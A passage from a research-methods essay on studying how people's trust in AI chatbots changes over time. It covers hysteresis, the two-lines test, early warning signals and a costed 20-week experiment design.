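| Unequal response to good and bad events | Ratings just before and just after successes and failures of the same size |
| Levelling off | At least four surveys, closer together early on, when trust changes fastest |
| Threshold | Frequent measurements on both sides of each person's switch |
| Hysteresis | Ratings while reliability rises and falls at different speeds, and after it stops changing |
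| Rise and then fall | Several amounts of exposure on each side of the suspected peak |

Thresholds take a lot of effort to study because nobody knows in advance when a person will switch. Researchers can reduce that effort by recording behaviour continuously and asking about trust when the behaviour changes, for example when someone who uses a chatbot every day stops for a week. Those answers come after the switch, so researchers also need trust ratings collected on random days before it. In an experiment, they can introduce an AI error and measure trust before and after it.

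### Changing reliability at different speeds

To tell hysteresis from slow learning, researchers can compare how trust responds to fast and slow changes in reliability. In Lee and See's equation, trust moves toward its target at a rate set by a time constant, τ. If the target rises or falls steadily by v points a day, trust ends up lagging it by about v · τ points, which puts trust below the target during a rise and above it during a fall. At the same reliability, someone whose chatbot is getting worse will therefore trust it about 2 · v · τ points more than someone whose chatbot is improving.

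When τ is five days, the gap shrinks as the changes slow down. The last column shows what would happen if a person's history also had a lasting effect of 15 points in the same direction.

| Change in reliability per day | Gap from slow learning alone | Gap with a lasting effect as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20 points | 35 points |
| 1 point | 10 points | 25 points |
| 0.2 points | 2 points | 17 points |

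If a gap remains even when reliability changes very slowly, that is evidence of hysteresis. But moving reliability from 55% to 95% at 0.2 points a day takes 200 days, and moving it back takes another 200. Changing reliability quickly and then waiting to see whether the gap closes would take less time.

Neither method is conclusive if people learn more slowly as they gain experience, as in Guo and Yang's model. Slow learning could then look like a permanent effect in any study of ordinary length. Giving people the same numbers of right and wrong answers in different orders helps distinguish the two, because order doesn't affect final trust in that model.

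### When a fitted curve falls and the data do not

Researchers usually test for a rise and fall by fitting a quadratic curve, y = c + ax + bx². The coefficient b can be negative when the outcome only levels off, but researchers often conclude from a negative, statistically significant b that the outcome rises and then falls.

Suppose people get between zero and four hours of AI help a week, and their scores on a test improve by the following amounts.

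| Hours of help | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual improvement | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best-fitting quadratic | 0.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The fourth hour does no harm, but the fitted curve falls by 0.8 points because a parabola can't stay flat. It has to bend to match the steep rise at the start, and it keeps bending until it turns down. More data would make the estimate of b more precise but wouldn't correct this mistake.

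*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) proposes a test that avoids this problem. Researchers fit one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. To conclude that the outcome rises and then falls, they need the first line to slope up, the second to slope down, and each slope to be statistically significant by itself. In the example, splitting the data between one and two hours gives slopes of 4 and 0, so there is no evidence of a fall.

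The two lines don't have to describe the data well, since each only estimates an average slope. They must be allowed to have a gap between them, because forcing them to meet lets the data on one side affect the slope on the other. Simonsohn's procedure chooses the break to strengthen the evidence for the weaker line at the expense of the other. After a reader found an example where the test gave about 20% false positives, Simonsohn recommended standard errors that allow the noise to differ between the two sides.

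*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalyzes a published study of AI use and creativity. The study asked creative workers how much they used AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and asked their supervisors to rate the workers' creativity. It found a significant quadratic term across 188 worker-supervisor pairs and concluded that moderate users were the most creative. But the two-lines test found no significant fall in creativity at higher AI use (p = 0.81). About 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2 for AI use, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn excluded scores below 2, the quadratic's apparent fall disappeared.

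The test had fewer than 19 people near the top of the scale, so it could easily have missed a real fall in creativity with heavy use. Like Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the study also compared different people, so it couldn't show how one person changes as they use AI more. Kirk and colleagues' trial partly solved this by randomly assigning people to levels of warmth, but it had five levels, which would leave only two or three for fitting each line.

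### Looking for two stable states

A person whose trust has two stable levels should tend to stay near one of them, return to it after small disturbances, and occasionally switch to the other. Researchers have looked for such patterns in other psychological data, mostly people's ratings of their emotions.

Testing a method on simulated data shows whether it can work at all. *Recovering Within-Person Dynamics from Psychological Time Series* (2022) simulated ratings from an invented system of emotions with known rules, then analyzed them with the most popular statistical tools. The rules were difficult to work out from the fitted models, and impossible when the ratings were too far apart in time. The tools did reliably recover some general characteristics of the system.

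A newer method, fitlandr, estimates which way a person's ratings tend to move from each position and how much they vary at random. According to *Unlocking nonlinear dynamics and multistability from intensive longitudinal data* (2026), the method recovered two stable states from simulated emotions, even with moderate noise. It was then tested on real ratings from two people. Both people often gave high or low ratings and seldom gave ones in between, but fitlandr found two stable states in only one person's ratings.

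Ruth's trust ratings could have two peaks even if her trust doesn't have two stable states. If she asks about tax concepts on weekdays and deductions at weekends, she may rate her trust at 6 on weekdays and 3 at weekends. The ratings differ because her questions differ, and neither level would persist if she changed her routine. Someone with two stable states could stay at either level of trust while asking the same questions.

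Hidden Markov models, like the one Li, Lu and Yin fitted to people's decisions, offer another approach. *Modelling Psychological Time Series with Multilevel Hidden Markov Models* (Aarts and Haslbeck, 2024) evaluates them for repeated psychological measurements. Fitting such a model doesn't show that trust moves in steps, because the model would also divide a steady decline into steps. Researchers have to compare it with a model of gradual change. That comparison isn't simple. *Inspecting Gradual and Abrupt Changes in Emotion Dynamics* notes that earlier methods for tracking changes in a person's emotional patterns could handle gradual or abrupt change, but not both.

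### Early warnings of a switch

If researchers could predict a switch, they would know when to measure more often. Some systems recover from disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Suppose the distance between Ruth's trust and its usual level follows the rule

tomorrow's distance = φ × today's distance + noise.

After three days, an eighth of a disturbance remains when φ is 0.5, and almost three-quarters remains when φ is 0.9. Each day's rating also becomes more similar to the last as φ rises, a pattern called rising autocorrelation. The variance of her ratings is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ², so the standard deviation nearly doubles as φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. Rising autocorrelation and rising variance are the best-known early warning signals.

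Early support came from one man with a history of depression, who reported his mood ten times a day for almost eight months while reducing his medication. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* reports that the autocorrelation of several of his moods rose before he relapsed on day 127.

Larger studies have been disappointing. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that followed individuals over time. The table shows how often autocorrelation, calculated over a moving window, rose before a large change in symptoms, and how often it rose in people without such a change.

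| People studied | Reports | Warning before a change | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | Once a day for six months | 24–30% | 24–30% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | Five a day for four months | 25–36% | 16–25% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | Five a day for four months | 37–42% | 6–22% |
| 41 adults with depression | Five a day for four months | 44% | 27% |

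The studies used different settings, so small differences between the rows mean little. In the study of young adults, the signals were almost useless. *Anticipating Transitions in Mental Health in At-Risk Youths* reports that, across all the methods tried, a warning came before 26% of changes on average, and about 25% of people without a change had a false alarm. Helmich and colleagues list 26 people in that study with a change and 71 without. At those rates, about 7 of the 26 and 18 of the 71 would have had a warning. About 28% of the people with a warning would then have had a change, compared with 27% of all 97 people.

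One reason for the failures is that many sudden changes have no slow build-up. Helmich and colleagues explain that researchers shouldn't expect warnings when a strong shock causes the change or conditions shift abruptly. Both could easily happen with AI. A large tax penalty might destroy Ruth's trust in a day, and an overnight update might make her chatbot much worse. Slow recovery would be more likely if many small disappointments gradually weakened her trust.

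Ratings can also hide a real signal. Variance should rise as a switch approaches, but over a long study people may use a smaller part of the scale, which lowers it. Signals can also appear without a switch. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show these signals but never switch. *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* checks for false signals by shuffling the order of the ratings and repeating the analysis. A signal that remains after shuffling is probably false, because shuffling destroys any real build-up.

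Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* that studies of these signals often didn't test the theory properly. The theory applies only if a person starts out near a single stable level, the signals come shortly before the change, and researchers measure the variables in which stability is weakening. The signals may still work, but these conditions make them harder to use for trust in AI because nobody has established which variables to measure.

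### Fifteen cases per person

Experiments on AI usually collect far fewer ratings from each person. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 adults in the UK to assess an AI that looked for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 images, each with the AI's score for melanoma, a score for how reliable its prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. After each image, they rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy.

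The researchers found no evidence that people's trust came closer to the AI's actual performance as they saw more cases. When they tried to model how this calibration changed from case to case, they could not get reliable estimates. They took this as a clear sign of overfitting, which means using a model too complicated for the data, so they did not report those results.

The study's 418 participants saw 6,270 cases in total, but each person saw only 15, and adding participants would not have changed that. Fifteen cases also give little information about an AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, its share of right answers in 15 cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 10 percentage points. Even a dermatologist who knew every correct diagnosis would struggle to tell this AI from one that was right 90% of the time. The participants were not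 experts, and only the researchers had the correct diagnoses. The result is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't improve calibration.

### Changing chatbots and users who leave

Even with many measurements, a study of ordinary chatbot use has to separate changes in people from changes in the chatbot. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the trust people learn from experience can shift when a system suddenly behaves differently. If a developer updates a chatbot halfway through a study, everyone's trust may drop on the same day. A researcher could mistake the sudden fall in average trust for a threshold in how people respond to experience.

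Researchers can more easily separate the effects of experience from those of updates if participants join in different weeks. The effects of an update should appear on the same date for everyone, while those of experience should appear after a similar amount of use. Researchers can also avoid updates by running a fixed version of a model themselves, but participants then use a product that may soon be out of date.

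The reliability that people experience can change even if the chatbot doesn't. In the first section's example, Ruth's chatbot was right on 95% of questions about tax concepts and 60% of questions about deductions. If 80% of her questions are about concepts, it is right 88% of the time. If she learns the concepts and 80% of her questions are then about deductions, it is right only 67% of the time. If her trust fell from 0.88 to 0.67, it would still be well calibrated. But if a survey didn't record her questions, researchers couldn't tell this fall from a loss of trust that occurred without any change in the reliability she experienced.

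Users who stop answering the survey cause a worse problem. If each of the 100 people in the earlier example, whose trust drops from 0.9 to 0.3 on different days, stops answering as soon as their trust drops, the average among the remaining respondents stays at 0.9 until the last one leaves. The survey shows fewer respondents but no decline in trust, even though all 100 people lost trust.

Standard corrections for missing answers wouldn't help here. They usually assume that people who stop answering resemble those who continue and whose earlier answers were similar. But everyone's earlier answers were 0.9, so nothing in the data distinguishes the people who were about to stop. Researchers need to keep in touch with people who have given up the chatbot and pay them to continue answering.

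### A study that could tell the shapes apart

An experiment could deal with most of these problems by controlling the chatbot's reliability for several months. In the design sketched here, 750 people would be split into five groups of 150. Each person would complete 100 ten-minute sessions, five days a week for 20 weeks, and answer ten two-choice questions per session. The mix of topics would stay the same.

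The chatbot would run on one fixed model. Researchers would prepare its answers in advance and plant convincing errors to set its reliability.

| Group | Sessions 1–20 | Sessions 21–40 | Sessions 41–60 | Sessions 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Good period first, sudden changes | 75% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Bad period first, sudden changes | 75% | 55% | 95% | 75% |
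| Good period first, gradual changes | 75% | Up to 95% and back | Down to 55% and back | 75% |
| Bad period first, gradual changes | 75% | Down to 55% and back | Up to 95% and back | 75% |

By session 60, the chatbot would have given every group about 450 right answers out of 600. The last 40 sessions would then separate three explanations:

| If... | Then in sessions 61–100... |
|---|---|
| every answer counts equally, whatever the order | all groups trust the chatbot about equally |
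| recent answers count more | people who had the bad period first trust it more, but the gap closes |
| early experience has a lasting effect | people who had the good period first still trust it more at the end |

The group whose chatbot stays the same would show how much trust changes through boredom or practice. Comparing sudden and gradual changes would show whether people tolerate a slow decline in the chatbot that would make them give it up if it happened at once.

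For each question, people would give their own answer, decide whether to open the chatbot's answer and then whether to check a reference page, and give a final answer. They would earn a small bonus for being right and see the correct answers at the end of the session. Researchers could then measure separately whether people used the chatbot, checked it and accepted its errors. People who stopped opening the chatbot could stay in the study and keep answering questions for the same basic pay. They would no longer see its answers, as is usually the case when people give up a tool.

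To test the effect of frequent questions, half the participants would rate their trust after every session and the other half once a week. People would start in different weeks so that a news story about AI wouldn't reach everyone at the same session.

*Early warning signals and critical transitions in psychopathology* (2021) recommends defining relevant shifts in advance and testing demanding survey schedules in a pilot study. For chatbot use, a shift could mean that someone opened the chatbot for at least 70% of questions in one week and for no more than 30% in each of the next two. Researchers could shuffle the order of each person's sessions to estimate how often such a shift would appear by chance.

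If a third of the participants left the study, 100 would remain in each group. Ventura and colleagues found that people's average trust ratings had a standard deviation of 13 points out of 100. With the same spread, a comparison between two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points (2.8 × 13 × √(2/100) = 5.1). But this assumes that the people who left were similar across groups. If many more people left after a bad start, the comparison would be biased, however many remained.

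Ventura and colleagues paid £12 an hour, or £7.20 a person, for a total of about £3,000 for 418 people. At that hourly rate, a ten-minute session would cost £2. The full study would cost up to £150,000 (750 × 100 × £2) before bonuses, recruitment fees and staff. A pilot with 30 people for four weeks would cost £1,200. Leaving out the two groups with gradual changes would save up to £60,000, but the study could no longer show whether people miss a decline because it is slow.
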